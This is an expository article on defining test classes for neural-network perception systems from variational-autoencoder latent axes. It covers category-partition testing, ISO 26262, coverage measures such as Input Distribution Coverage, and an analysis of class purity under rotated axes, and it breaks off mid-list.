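# Disentangled latent factors and the definition of test classes for neural networks

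## Test classes, operating conditions and latent variables

Equivalence class testing is a way of choosing test inputs for software. A program usually accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so the tester divides them into groups, called equivalence classes or test classes, and runs a few members of each. The method was developed for programs with written requirements, which determine how the inputs are divided. A neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images has no such requirements, so some researchers have tried to learn the classes from data. They train a generative model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, divide the range of each number into intervals, and use the intervals as test classes. A class helps a safety engineer if it corresponds to a real condition, such as rain at night. Whether it does depends on what each number encodes. Ideally,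 each number tracks one property of the scene, which machine learning researchers call a disentangled representation.

### Classes drawn from written requirements

Using one input to stand for a class requires an assumption about the program, and Ostrand and Balcer (1988) described two versions of it in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*. A tester looking for errors assumes that any member of the class would expose an error as well as any other, while a tester who wants confidence in the program assumes that a correct result on one member is a reason to expect correct results on all of them. This assumption is usually called the uniformity hypothesis. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states it formally: for every test τ in a class U, if the program passes τ, it passes all of U.

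Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, illustrate the uniformity hypothesis with a car's brakes. The tester splits speed into the ranges 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. Under the hypothesis, tests at 35 and 72 km/h give the same result. This is false if a fault only sets in at 60 km/h, and a test at 35 km/h would then miss it. Practical guidance is sometimes less careful about this possibility. Eclipse S-CORE's guide for engineers, *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, presents equal treatment within a class as the principle of the method and concludes that one test per class is enough.

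Ostrand and Balcer's category-partition method derives the ranges from the text of the specification. The tester lists the inputs of a function and the conditions in its environment, then marks every phrase that describes how the function's behaviour depends on them. Each marked property becomes a category, and the tester splits each category into choices. Ostrand and Balcer's example is a command called "find", which prints every line of a file that contains a given pattern. Its half-page description includes the rule that a pattern containing a blank must be in quotation marks. They derived seven categories from that description.

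| Category | Choices |
|---|---|
| Pattern size | empty; one character; many characters; longer than any line |
| Quoting | quoted; not quoted; badly quoted |
| Blanks in the pattern | none; one; several |
| Quotation marks in the pattern | none; one; several |
| File name | valid; no such file; omitted |
| Occurrences in the file | none; one; several |
| Occurrences on a matching line | one; several |

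Taking one choice from each category gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,944 combinations. Many are impossible, such as an empty pattern with several blanks, and rules that exclude these leave 678. A missing file causes the same error whatever the pattern looks like, so it needs only one test. Testing each of four such choices only once leaves 125 combinations, and doing the same for three unusual choices leaves 40.

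The categories come from the specification, but the choices may also draw on experience or knowledge of the code. For a sorting program, Ostrand and Balcer would test arrays of size 0, size 1, sizes 2 to 100 and sizes above 100. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would add a division at 256.

A development team used the method on 91 procedures of a version-control system, ran 1,022 test cases and fixed 39 bugs. An independent group then found 61 further problems, 19 of them faults in the implementation, so either some of the classes were not uniform or some situations had no class. Testers who distrust their classes can fall back on drawing tests from each class in proportion to its size. According to *PSALM* (2025), there is a proof that this strategy does at least as well as purely random testing whatever the partition, though the tester has to know the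 relative sizes.

### Safety standards and the operational design domain

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and its Part 6 covers software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces requirement 9.4.4 of the 2011 edition, under which developers must derive test cases for software units using methods from a table. The table lists analysis of requirements, generation and analysis of equivalence classes, analysis of boundary values, and error guessing. The 2018 edition also covers software unit verification and lists the methods in Table 8. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (De Luca, De Angelis et al., 2026) cites that table as mandating equivalence classes for software with a high automotive safety integrity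 level (the grade, from A to D, that sets how much rigour a component needs). The tables in Part 6 grade methods as recommended or highly recommended for each level, so "mandating" is a little strong.

With ordinary code, an engineer can recover test classes even if the specification is missing. De Luca and colleagues trace the possible execution paths through compiled firmware and put two inputs in the same class if they produce identical outputs. One of their functions writes 1 for inputs above 1,344, 2 for inputs from 540 to 688, and 3 for everything else, so the last class consists of two separate ranges. Uniformity holds by construction, within the limits of the analysis, but the classes show only what the code does, not whether that behavior is correct.

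For automated vehicles, the operational design domain comes closest to a written account of the inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, quotes a definition of it as the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features. An operating condition is one of these circumstances, such as heavy rain, stated in words or in measurable terms. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites a standard vocabulary, ISO 34503:2023, as the taxonomy for road vehicles. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) notes that these taxonomies usually consist of qualitative terms and that the step from them to concrete test cases remains unstructured.

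### Why a camera image has no specification to divide

The brakes receive a speed as input, so "30 to 80 km/h" specifies a set of inputs exactly. "Heavy rain" doesn't do this for a camera-based detector, which receives an array of pixel values, because nobody can write down the rule that an array must satisfy to count as a picture of heavy rain.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* uses a pedestrian detector to show why specification is difficult. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, is roughly a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, but it misses a person in a wheelchair. Being less than eight feet tall is roughly a necessary condition, but almost everything meets it. The first condition is more useful, but "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define over pixels than "pedestrian". Partial specifications are still possible.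 For instance, one can require that the detector's answer not change if the whole image shifts one pixel to the right. A complete specification is out of reach, which conflicts with ISO 26262 because, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the standard implicitly assumes that developers have specified all functionality.

The method still works on the parts of a machine learning project that have written requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to a rule about the size and annotation of a data set. Sets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 fully annotated images pass, and a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. These classes concern the number of images, not what the images show.

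### Sharing a condition and sharing a result

Experts can nevertheless name conditions they consider relevant, and people can sort images by looking at them. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) examines what a tester can claim from such a sorting. It starts from a set of categories and an evaluation function. Each input falls under exactly one element of each category, and the function assigns a value to each pair of input and network output, for example whether the output is correct. A network demonstrates *believed equivalence* on a test set if any two test inputs that agree in every category receive the same evaluation. The equivalence is called "believed" because the definition covers only the tests run so far.

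In the paper's example, a network detects vehicles ahead. The categories are time (day or night) and front vehicle (present or absent), which makes four classes. The network has handled every daytime image with a vehicle correctly, but then it misses a white trailer truck in heavy snow. If the engineers judge the network to be at fault, they change it. Otherwise the classes were too coarse, and the engineers either split an existing element (white vehicles and others) or add a new category (snow or no snow).

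Saying that two images share a condition is different from saying that the network treats them alike. Anyone can see that both images show a vehicle in daylight, but finding out whether the network treats them alike requires running it. In the truck example, the images shared the condition but the network treated them differently. Ostrand and Balcer describe a similar distinction in earlier work on ordinary programs, between inputs that a program should treat the same way and inputs that it does treat the same way. Testers of those programs could intersect the two groupings, because the path through the code shows which inputs get the same treatment. This method is mostly unavailable for neural networks because, as Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage*, the same components of a network run for every input.

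Cheng and Yan tested how finely a network's inputs must be divided before it behaves alike within each class. They used a small lane-keeping network with six numerical inputs and counted behaviour as alike when the steering commands fell in the same one of five bands. Each input began as a single interval, and their program split an interval whenever two tests in the same class produced commands in different bands. Lateral velocity had 28 intervals after 1,000 tests and 41 after 80,000. In a cruise-control network, the car's own speed had 307 intervals after 10,000 tests, and the count was still rising. The splits also depended on the order in which the program considered the inputs. When the lane-keeping order was reversed, lateral velocity had one interval after 1,000 tests instead of 28. Intervals that fit a network's behaviour can therefore be very narrow and depend partly on the search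 method, even when, as here, each input has a name and a unit.

Wiesbrock proposes a weaker requirement for machine learning, that classes be refined until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. This allows for occasional errors and seems the more realistic reading of uniformity for a perception network, though Wiesbrock concedes that such systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources. It also means that overall accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If a classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs.

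### The variational autoencoder

A test method that learns its classes from images needs a substitute for variables such as speed or lateral velocity. Dola and colleagues argue that the training data implicitly define a feature space, which can replace the missing specification. To find that space, they use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn without labels to compress inputs and reconstruct them.

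The *encoder* takes an image *x* and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of perhaps six or eight latent axes. These describe a normal distribution over codes, *q*(*z*|*x*), whose centre is the *mean code*. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, keep only the mean code and discard the standard deviations. Each image then has one fixed position, which determines the interval it falls in.

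The *decoder* maps in the other direction, from a code *z* to a distribution over images, *p*(*x*|*z*), from which one can obtain a reconstruction. The model also has a *prior*, *p*(*z*), which specifies how codes are distributed before any image is observed. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, with independent axes that each have mean 0 and variance 1.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible over the *N* training images:

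$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x_i)}\big[\log p(x_i\mid z)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the reconstruction term. It is high if codes drawn from an image's cloud let the decoder restore that image. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, here the image's cloud from the prior. For normal distributions it has a simple form, a sum over the axes:

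$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big)$$

The two terms pull against each other. Reconstruction is easiest with narrow clouds that lie far apart, whereas the KL term is zero only if every cloud sits at the origin with unit width, and then the code carries no information about the image. An axis with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing. An axis that places an image precisely, say with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, costs about 2.3. It pays to use an axis only where it improves the reconstruction by more than its cost. (β-VAE, a later variant, multiplies the KL term by a factor greater than one.)

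### Generative factors and the dSprites images

A *generative factor* is a property, such as lighting, position or object type, that varies across the data and helps determine each input. Software testers tend to call this a "feature". Nobody has a full list of the factors in road images or knows their values in each image, so researchers often study generative factors using artificial data, where both are known.

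The data set dSprites is a standard choice. Each image is black and white, measures 64 by 64 pixels, and shows one flat shape. A program generated the images from five factors: shape (square, ellipse or heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Five numbers are therefore enough to identify an image with 4,096 pixel values.

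A code is *disentangled* if each informative axis follows one generative factor and each factor has its own axis. It is *entangled* if an axis mixes several factors. Suppose one axis of a model trained on dSprites follows horizontal position and another follows vertical position. An interval at the low end of the horizontal axis then contains the shapes near the left edge, and a tester can call it "object on the left". If the axes instead follow the sum and the difference of the two positions, they carry the same information and the decoder can restore the images just as well. But an interval on either axis then contains shapes along a diagonal band, some near the left edge and some near the right, so no ordinary description of the object's position fits the class.

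Dola and colleagues show a variational autoencoder with six latent axes on these data. Judged by eye, five of the axes follow horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth encodes nothing. The KL divergence of its values from the standard normal distribution is only 0.0014, roughly three orders of magnitude below those of the other five. This result is close to the ideal case, on images that a program generated from five separate factors.

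Neither term of the training objective contains a generative factor, so a good match between axes and factors must come from something other than the objective. Byun and Rayadurgam give the hypothetical example of a model trained on handwritten digits, in which a latent variable encodes stroke thickness and a tester could divide it into three levels. They acknowledge that one can assume no control over which human-understandable feature a variable learns, but they still apply category partitioning to the latent variables.

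## From latent axes to test classes

### From an image to a set of intervals

To divide latent variables into test classes, a tester first trains a variational autoencoder on the training images of the network under test. The encoder then turns each test image into a mean code. Dola and colleagues filter the images before this step, because an encoder returns a code for any array of pixels, even random noise. Their filter trains the encoder a little further on each image alone and measures how much the image's likelihood under the model increases. A large increase means that the image is unlike the training data, so it does not count toward coverage. Filtering 10,000 handwritten digits took more than two hours, while the fastest encoder needed under two seconds.

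Next, the tester discards the axes that carry no information. Dola and colleagues drop any axis whose average KL divergence from the prior is below 0.01, a threshold they chose after looking for gaps in the values. Keeping these axes would distort the score. In one model of clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST data set, the mean codes on an uninformative axis were so close to zero that 18 of its 20 intervals were empty.

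The tester then cuts each remaining axis into *n* intervals of equal probability under the prior. Let *Q* be the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, so that *Q*(*p*) is the value with a share *p* of the distribution below it. Interval *j* is

$$\Big[\,Q\big(\tfrac{j-1}{n}\big),\;Q\big(\tfrac{j}{n}\big)\Big),\qquad j=1,\dots,n.$$

With four intervals the cuts fall at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and the outer two intervals have no outer limit.

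The intervals have equal probability under the prior, but they may hold different numbers of images. The prior describes codes drawn from the images' clouds, while the tester uses only the centre of each cloud, and the centres are less spread out. On each axis, the variance of all the clouds together is the variance of the centres plus the average of σ². If the total variance is 1, the average of σ² is 0.5 and the centres follow a normal distribution, then each of the two outermost of 20 intervals holds about 1% of the images instead of 5%.

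Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by placing the cuts on each axis so that every interval holds the same share of the observed training codes. The cells can still be unequally full, because the axes can be correlated.

### Counting cells and combinations

A latent cell is the region formed by choosing one interval on each of several axes. Byun and Rayadurgam choose an interval on every axis. Their measure, manifold combination coverage, is the share of these cells that contain at least one test image. Dividing each of *k* axes into *n* intervals gives *n*<sup>*k*</sup> cells, so their experiment, with eight axes of three intervals each, had 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 cells.

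Dola and colleagues object that this measure includes uninformative axes, counts images unlike the training data, and includes cells that hardly any image could reach. The first objection doesn't seem to apply to the 2020 experiment. On an uninformative axis, almost every image would fall in the middle section of the three, which would limit coverage to about a third of the cells. The test images covered 83.6% of the cells, so all eight axes must have carried some information.

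The objection they consider most important is that the number of cells grows too fast. One of their own models has 63 informative axes, and with 20 intervals on each the number of cells is of the order of 10<sup>81</sup>. Their measure, Input Distribution Coverage, therefore looks at only *t* axes at a time. The number of *t*-way combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t}\,n^{t},$$

where the first factor counts the ways to pick *t* axes and the second counts the ways to pick an interval on each. The *t*-way coverage of a test suite is the share of these combinations that occur in it.

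A small example uses the dSprites shapes. Five of the autoencoder's ten axes are informative, and each of those has four intervals, so for *t* = 1 there are 5 × 4 = 20 combinations. The filter rejects one of the suite's four images because it is entirely black. Each of the other three lies in one interval per axis, so together they could cover at most 15 combinations. Some share an interval, so they cover only 11, or 55%. Dola and colleagues then picked codes in the nine missing intervals and decoded them, and two generated images were enough to cover all nine.

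The test classes also exclude combinations of intervals that are too improbable. If the axes are independent and normal, very few codes lie very close to the origin or very far from it. With five axes, 99.99% of codes lie at a distance between 0.25 and 5.22 from the origin. A combination counts only if it includes at least one code in that range.

The settings have a large effect on the score. Dola and colleagues found that 2-way coverage levelled off early, so for most experiments they chose *t* = 3 and 20 intervals to leave room for the score to rise as they added tests. With these settings, the standard test sets they tried scored at or below 80%. A score such as 60% is therefore meaningful only alongside its settings, and a tester could raise it by using wider intervals.

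### Do the cells correspond to anything?

Byun and Rayadurgam checked whether their cells had any connection with what the images show. They trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and encoded images from its extension EMNIST, which has 28,000 images of each digit. They then measured the association between cell and digit with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association):

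$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(m-1)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of images, *m* is the smaller of the number of digits and the number of cells, and χ² measures how far the image counts for each combination of digit and cell depart from those expected if digit and cell were unrelated. The result was 0.83, compared with 0.13 for neuron coverage, which records the neurons that a test suite activates, and 0.42 for neuron boundary coverage, which records neurons driven outside the range of outputs seen in training.

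The low figure for neuron coverage is unsurprising, because nearly the same neurons respond to every digit. Each digit alone activated about 73.4% of the neurons, and all ten together activated 73.5%. The two kinds of coverage are also hard to compare on one scale, because an image activates many neurons but lies in exactly one cell.

A more serious worry is that thousands of thinly filled cells could produce a high V by chance. If every cell held a single image, V would be 1 even if the cells were meaningless, because each cell would match exactly one digit. Byun and Rayadurgam don't report the table of counts or a correction for chance, but their other figures are enough to estimate the chance level. If digit and cell were unrelated, χ² would be about (10 − 1) × (*c* − 1) on average, where *c* is the number of occupied cells, and V would be about the square root of (*c* − 1)/*N*, where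 *N* is the number of images. Coverage of 83.6% means roughly 5,485 occupied cells. With 280,000 images, or 51 per occupied cell, the chance level is about 0.14, and correcting for it lowers V only from 0.83 to about 0.82.

The association is probably real if the statistic was computed on the whole set. On a sample of 10,000 images spread over 3,000 cells, chance alone would give a value of about 0.55.

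However, the cells mix different digits. Images of the digit 1 occupied 14.1% of all cells, images of the digit 4 occupied 29.9%, and the percentages for all ten digits add up to 214.6%. Since the whole set occupied 83.6% of cells, the average occupied cell contains images of about 2.6 different digits. With V as high as 0.83, many of these digits must appear in only a few images in a cell where another digit has a large majority.

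A perfect association between cells and digits would not show that any single axis has a meaning. Suppose a model has two axes with two intervals each, and all four cells are equally full. Images of 1 occupy the low–low and high–high cells, and images of 7 occupy the other two. The cell determines the digit exactly, so V is 1. But each interval on either axis contains 1s and 7s in equal numbers, so V for an axis alone is 0. V for the cells measures how well the code as a whole separates the digits, and we would expect good separation from a code that lets the decoder redraw them. Finding out whether an axis follows stroke thickness would require comparing it with measurements of stroke thickness.

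### New factor values in dSprites

Dola and colleagues used dSprites to test more directly whether coverage responds to generative factors. They divided each axis into ten intervals and measured 3-way coverage. Five axes contain 10 sets of three, each with 10<sup>3</sup> combinations of intervals, which gives 10,000 combinations in total. They trained three autoencoder configurations ten times each, two of them β-TCVAEs and one a FactorVAE. Both types penalize dependence among the axes.

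The experiment compared adding images with a new factor value to a test suite with adding more images whose values the suite already contained. A suite with only two of the six sizes had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 70.93%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.16%. Dola and colleagues describe the second kind of addition as about nine times as large as the first, though here it was eighteen times as large. Across all factors and models, the smaller addition with new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons, or 78%.

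The effect was statistically significant for shape, size, horizontal position and vertical position, but not for orientation (p = 0.99). If the test was one-sided, as the hypothesis implies, a p-value so close to 1 means that the larger addition usually raised coverage more, opposite to the predicted effect.

Dola and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. The orientations are about nine degrees apart, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn. Once a suite contains the first ten orientations, later ones add no new pictures of squares, so an encoder that receives only pixels can't detect the change in label. This explanation is a conjecture, but a convincing one. More generally, a coverage measure learned from images can register a factor only to the extent that the factor changes the image.

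The experiment shows that coverage responds to new factor values, but not that one axis follows size and another follows position. Even if every axis mixed several factors, images of a new size would have new codes, and many of those codes would fall in combinations that the suite had not covered.

### Why disentangling models scored lower

Good test classes may not require disentangled axes. Dola and colleagues compared several autoencoders, including some trained to separate factors, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They used each model to measure the 3-way coverage of random suites of 1,000 to 10,000 test images. The two β-TCVAE models, which are trained to separate factors, scored lowest on all three data sets, FactorVAE came next, and the Two-Stage VAE scored highest. The Two-Stage VAE has no penalty for mixing factors,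 and it trains a second autoencoder on the codes of the first so that the final codes come closer to the standard normal prior.

The models differed in several ways at once. For example, the β-TCVAE models of clothing had four informative axes and the Two-Stage model had 15. But the number of axes doesn't affect the score directly. With *t* = 3 and 20 intervals, a single image covers one in 8,000 of the combinations, however many axes there are. The score depends on how evenly the images spread across the combinations. If an encoder distributed them perfectly evenly and independently, 10,000 random images would cover about 71% of the combinations, whatever the axes encoded, since 1 − *e*<sup>−10,000/8,000</sup> ≈ 0.71.

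Dola and colleagues also used maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far each model's codes were from the normal prior. The Two-Stage model was closest on every data set. On CIFAR-10 its distance was 0.016, against 0.126 and 0.136 for the β-TCVAE models. Dola and colleagues conclude that testers should prefer models with a small distance, because these give more sensitive scores. They also recommend models whose training aims to disentangle the axes, but in their comparison the two recommendations lead to different choices of model. A model can score high here by fitting the prior well, even if its axes are thoroughly mixed.

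### Coverage and the number of faults

A coverage measure would be useful even without interpretable axes if suites with higher coverage revealed more faults. Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between 3-way coverage and the number of misclassified images for every network and autoencoder they tried. They built 20 suites for each axis. The first suite contains all test images in the first interval, and each later suite adds the images in the next interval, until the last contains the whole test set.

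Because each suite contains the one before it, neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images can fall from one suite to the next. The experiment used Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the values. When two quantities both rise at every step, the coefficient is 1, whatever the connection between them. The number of images in the suite would correlate with the number of faults just as well. The experiment therefore gives almost no support to the claim that coverage predicts faults.

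On the digit images, the count of errors kept rising without a plateau, which Dola and colleagues take to mean that errors occur throughout the latent space. The networks classified about 98% of the images correctly, so the intervals contain a few errors among many correct results, and the uniformity hypothesis fails for them. Wiesbrock's weaker requirement, an equal failure rate within a class, might still hold, but these experiments didn't test it.

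Test suites should be the same size to be compared fairly. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl came closer to this in a study of nine networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a task of predicting steering angles from dashboard images. They went through a large pool of test images in a fixed random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to 10,000 images. Their autoencoders had seven axes, all divided into either five or six intervals, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells.

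The results depended heavily on the data. On MNIST, 7% to 8% of the images selected by manifold combination coverage revealed a failure, compared with 11% to 12% of randomly selected images. On CIFAR-10, the two methods hardly differed. On the steering task, 31% to 50% of the images selected by the coverage measure revealed a failure with five intervals and 40% to 65% with six, compared with 16% to 17% of randomly selected images. The test images for this task came from different circumstances than the training images, and Byun and colleagues suggest that measures that reward novelty do well in that situation.

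Selecting the images about which the network was least certain worked even better, with 56% to 78% on the steering task. Combining that method with a coverage measure generally made it worse at finding failures. Coverage did produce more balanced suites. Byun and colleagues scored how closely the mix of labels in a suite matched the mix in the training data, with 1 for a perfect match. On the steering task, random suites scored about 0.64 and suites chosen by coverage with five intervals about 0.80. But when they retrained the networks on the selected images, manifold combination coverage did worse on average than measures based on the network's neurons. They conclude that coverage measures for neural networks in general are not consistently effective.

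Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) independently assessed Input Distribution Coverage in *TEASMA*, which proposes a method for predicting how many faults a test set will detect. They tried the method with Input Distribution Coverage and three other measures on eight combinations of network and data set. Because one weakness may cause many errors, they grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and treated each cluster, rather than each image, as one fault. A test set's fault detection rate is the share of clusters from which it contains at least one image.

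They sampled subsets of many sizes from the training data and again found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 for Input Distribution Coverage. These subsets were not nested, but larger ones tend to have both higher coverage and more faults, so size can still account for much of the correlation. Likelihood-based surprise coverage had equally high correlations but predicted faults poorly, which confirms that a high coefficient is little evidence of practical value.

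Abbasishahkoo and colleagues fitted a curve from coverage to fault detection rate for each network, then used it to predict the rate for subsets of the test data. The curve's shape varied between networks, so the same coverage can correspond to different fault detection rates. With Input Distribution Coverage, the predictions rose and fell with the actual rates but were too low. The slope of actual against predicted rates was between 1.10 and 1.62, where 1 would be ideal. The typical error was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the mutation score, which measures how many deliberately damaged copies of the network a test set can distinguish from the original.

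They explain that Input Distribution Coverage takes no account of the network under test. An image that the network classifies correctly can raise coverage as much as one it misclassifies. Networks make fewer errors on their training data, so a curve fitted to that data underestimates the number of faults at each level of coverage. They still consider the measure useful where speed matters more than accuracy, since it ran about eight times faster than the mutation score.

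### Generating tests from cells

A tester can also start from the cells and generate images to fill them, instead of scoring an existing suite. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called CIT4DNN. The tool first builds a covering array, a table with one column per axis and an interval in each entry, arranged so that every feasible *t*-way combination of intervals occurs in at least one row. Each row describes one cell across all axes. The tool draws a random code from that cell, and if the code lies outside the permitted range of distances from the origin, a constraint solver replaces it with one inside the range. The decoder then turns the code into an image.

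Each row contains only one combination for any given choice of *t* axes, so full coverage needs at least *n*<sup>*t*</sup> rows. With *n* = 20 intervals, this is 400 rows for 2-way coverage and 8,000 for 3-way. The actual suites had 528 to 832 images for 2-way coverage and about 13,500 to 29,700 for 3-way.

The tester can target ordinary or rare codes by choosing the range of distances, where rare codes are those that are improbable under the prior. Random sampling is impractical for the rarest range in the study. For the digits, 1.5 billion random samples drawn in an hour covered only 88% of the 3-way combinations, while CIT4DNN covered them all in 74 seconds.

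Dola, McDaniel and colleagues looked for faults without using labels by running two networks trained on the same data and counting their disagreements. For the two steering tasks, the networks disagreed if their outputs had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. The table gives the share of generated images on which the networks disagreed, for the most probable 99% of codes and for the rarest range.

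| Data set | Informative axes | Ordinary codes | Rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 9 | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 12 | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 30 | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft runway images) | 8 | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 23 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Disagreement rose for four of the five data sets, most of all for the digits. But disagreement is an imperfect sign of a fault, because two networks can make the same mistake, and they can also disagree because the generated picture is ambiguous. Byun and Rayadurgam found ambiguous pictures in an earlier experiment that generated digits from random codes. They inspected 1,000 images that the network got wrong and judged only 663 to be valid tests. The others were confusing even to a person or had the wrong label. The CIT4DNN study checked how realistic its images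 were only for ordinary codes, so some of the extra disagreement on rare codes may come from poor images.

Some evidence suggests that covering latent combinations also produces variety that people would recognise. Human assessors had earlier chosen luminosity, orientation and pen moves as features of handwritten digits for another test generator, DeepHyperion-CS. On grids built from pairs of these features, CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare images together filled more squares than the images from DeepHyperion-CS. Variety also increased from 1-way to 2-way to 3-way coverage, but so did the number of images, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

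The covering array depends only on the number of axes, the number of intervals and the permitted distances, not on what the images show. The same array can therefore serve for digits and for runways if both models have the same number of axes. Shuffling its columns also gives a valid array. An entry such as "interval 3 on axis 5" specifies only a position, which the decoder turns into a picture.

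### Can a tester do without named axes?

Dola and colleagues accept that an axis may combine several factors, or that one factor may be spread over several axes. They argue that this doesn't matter for measuring coverage because the intervals span every value of every axis, so some part of the partition will include a feature however the encoder represents it. They see this as an advantage over methods such as DeepHyperion-CS, which need experts to choose the features in advance.

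The argument is sound for complete cells but weaker for *t*-way coverage, which does not measure combinations of more than *t* axes. For example, three axes might each have a low and a high interval, and an image might show rain exactly when it falls in the high interval on an odd number of axes. A suite with one image in each of the cells low–low–low, low–high–high, high–low–high and high–high–low contains all 12 two-way combinations, so its 2-way coverage is 100%, but none of its images shows rain. A real encoder is unlikely to produce this exact pattern, but the example shows that full *t*-way coverage guarantees the presence of a condition only if the condition depends on at most *t* axes. If rain had its own axis, with an interval that held only rainy images, even full 1-way coverage would guarantee a rainy image.

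Unnamed axes also make a gap in coverage harder to fill. If no image falls in a certain interval, the tester has to know what kind of image to collect. Decoding a few latent codes from the gap into images can help. Byun and colleagues left all 2s and 6s out of a small suite, and decoding the uncovered cells showed that some of the gaps were due to the missing digits. Another gap corresponded to a 0 in an unusual style. In both cases a person had to look at the pictures and decide what they had in common.

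Sometimes people cannot interpret any of a model's latent axes. For a later experiment, Dola and colleagues wanted to split their test images by a recognisable feature. They varied the axes of their MNIST models one at a time, identified the tilt of the digits, and sorted the images into those leaning left and those leaning right. They found no interpretable axis in their Fashion-MNIST models, so they used the data set's labels to separate footwear and bags from clothing.

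## What a latent interval can stand for

Even an interpretable axis may follow its factor only roughly. We can calculate exactly how much this matters in the simple two-factor example below, which is an illustration and not a model of real road images.

### Darkness and rain on rotated axes

Suppose that a camera's images vary in only two ways, darkness *a* and rain *b*. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Call an image dark if *a* is above 0 and wet if *b* is above 0, so half of all images are dark, half are wet and a quarter are both. A generative model has learned two latent axes, *u* and *v*, which are the factors rotated by an angle θ:

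$$u = a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta,\qquad v = -a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta .$$

At θ = 0, the axes are the factors. At θ = 45°, *u* is proportional to darkness plus rain, and *v* to rain minus darkness.

A plot of *a* against *b* is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the codes *u* and *v* are independent standard normal variables at every angle θ. Intervals of equal probability then hold equal shares of the images whatever the angle, and counting the images in each interval or cell would not reveal the rotation (a later section gives the general proof). Byun and Rayadurgam start from the autoencoder's assumption that latent variables are independent and suppose that each one represents an independent semantic feature. In this example *u* and *v* are always independent, but at most angles neither corresponds to a single factor.

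### Class purity

A tester who takes *u* for darkness might split it at the median and label the upper half "dark". Class purity is the share of inputs in a latent interval that meet the operating condition the interval is meant to represent, here the share of images with *u* > 0 that also have *a* > 0. Seen from the centre of the cloud, the upper half of *u* covers 180° of directions, and all but θ of those degrees are on the dark side. Since every direction is equally likely,

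$$\text{purity} = \frac{180^\circ-\theta}{180^\circ} = 1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

Purity is 94% at 10° and 75% at 45°. At 90°, where *u* is rain, it falls to 50%, which is no better than picking images at random.

Safety engineers often care more about extreme conditions than about the darker half of all images. The purity of a narrower class has no such simple formula, but it can be computed numerically because, for a given *u*, darkness is normally distributed with mean *u* cos θ and standard deviation sin θ. The table compares each upper interval of *u* with the upper interval of darkness that contains the same share of images.

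| Class | Purity at 10° | Purity at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 94% | 75% |
| Top quarter | 91% | 61% |
| Top 5% | 86% | 40% |

At 10° the correlation between *u* and darkness is 0.985, but about 14% of the images in the top 5% interval are not among the darkest 5%. Such misclassification is more common in narrow classes because most images in an extreme interval lie just above its lower limit, where a small error is enough to put them in the wrong class.

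At 10°, most of these errors are images that are almost as dark as the class requires. At 45°, some errors are serious, with one in 40 images in the top 5% interval brighter than the median image.

### One test per cell

Splitting both axes at the median gives four latent cells, and a tester might hope that one test from each would cover the four combinations of dark or light with wet or dry. At 45°, each cell straddles two combinations:

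- *u* high, *v* high: wet images, half of them dark
- *u* high, *v* low: dark images, half of them wet
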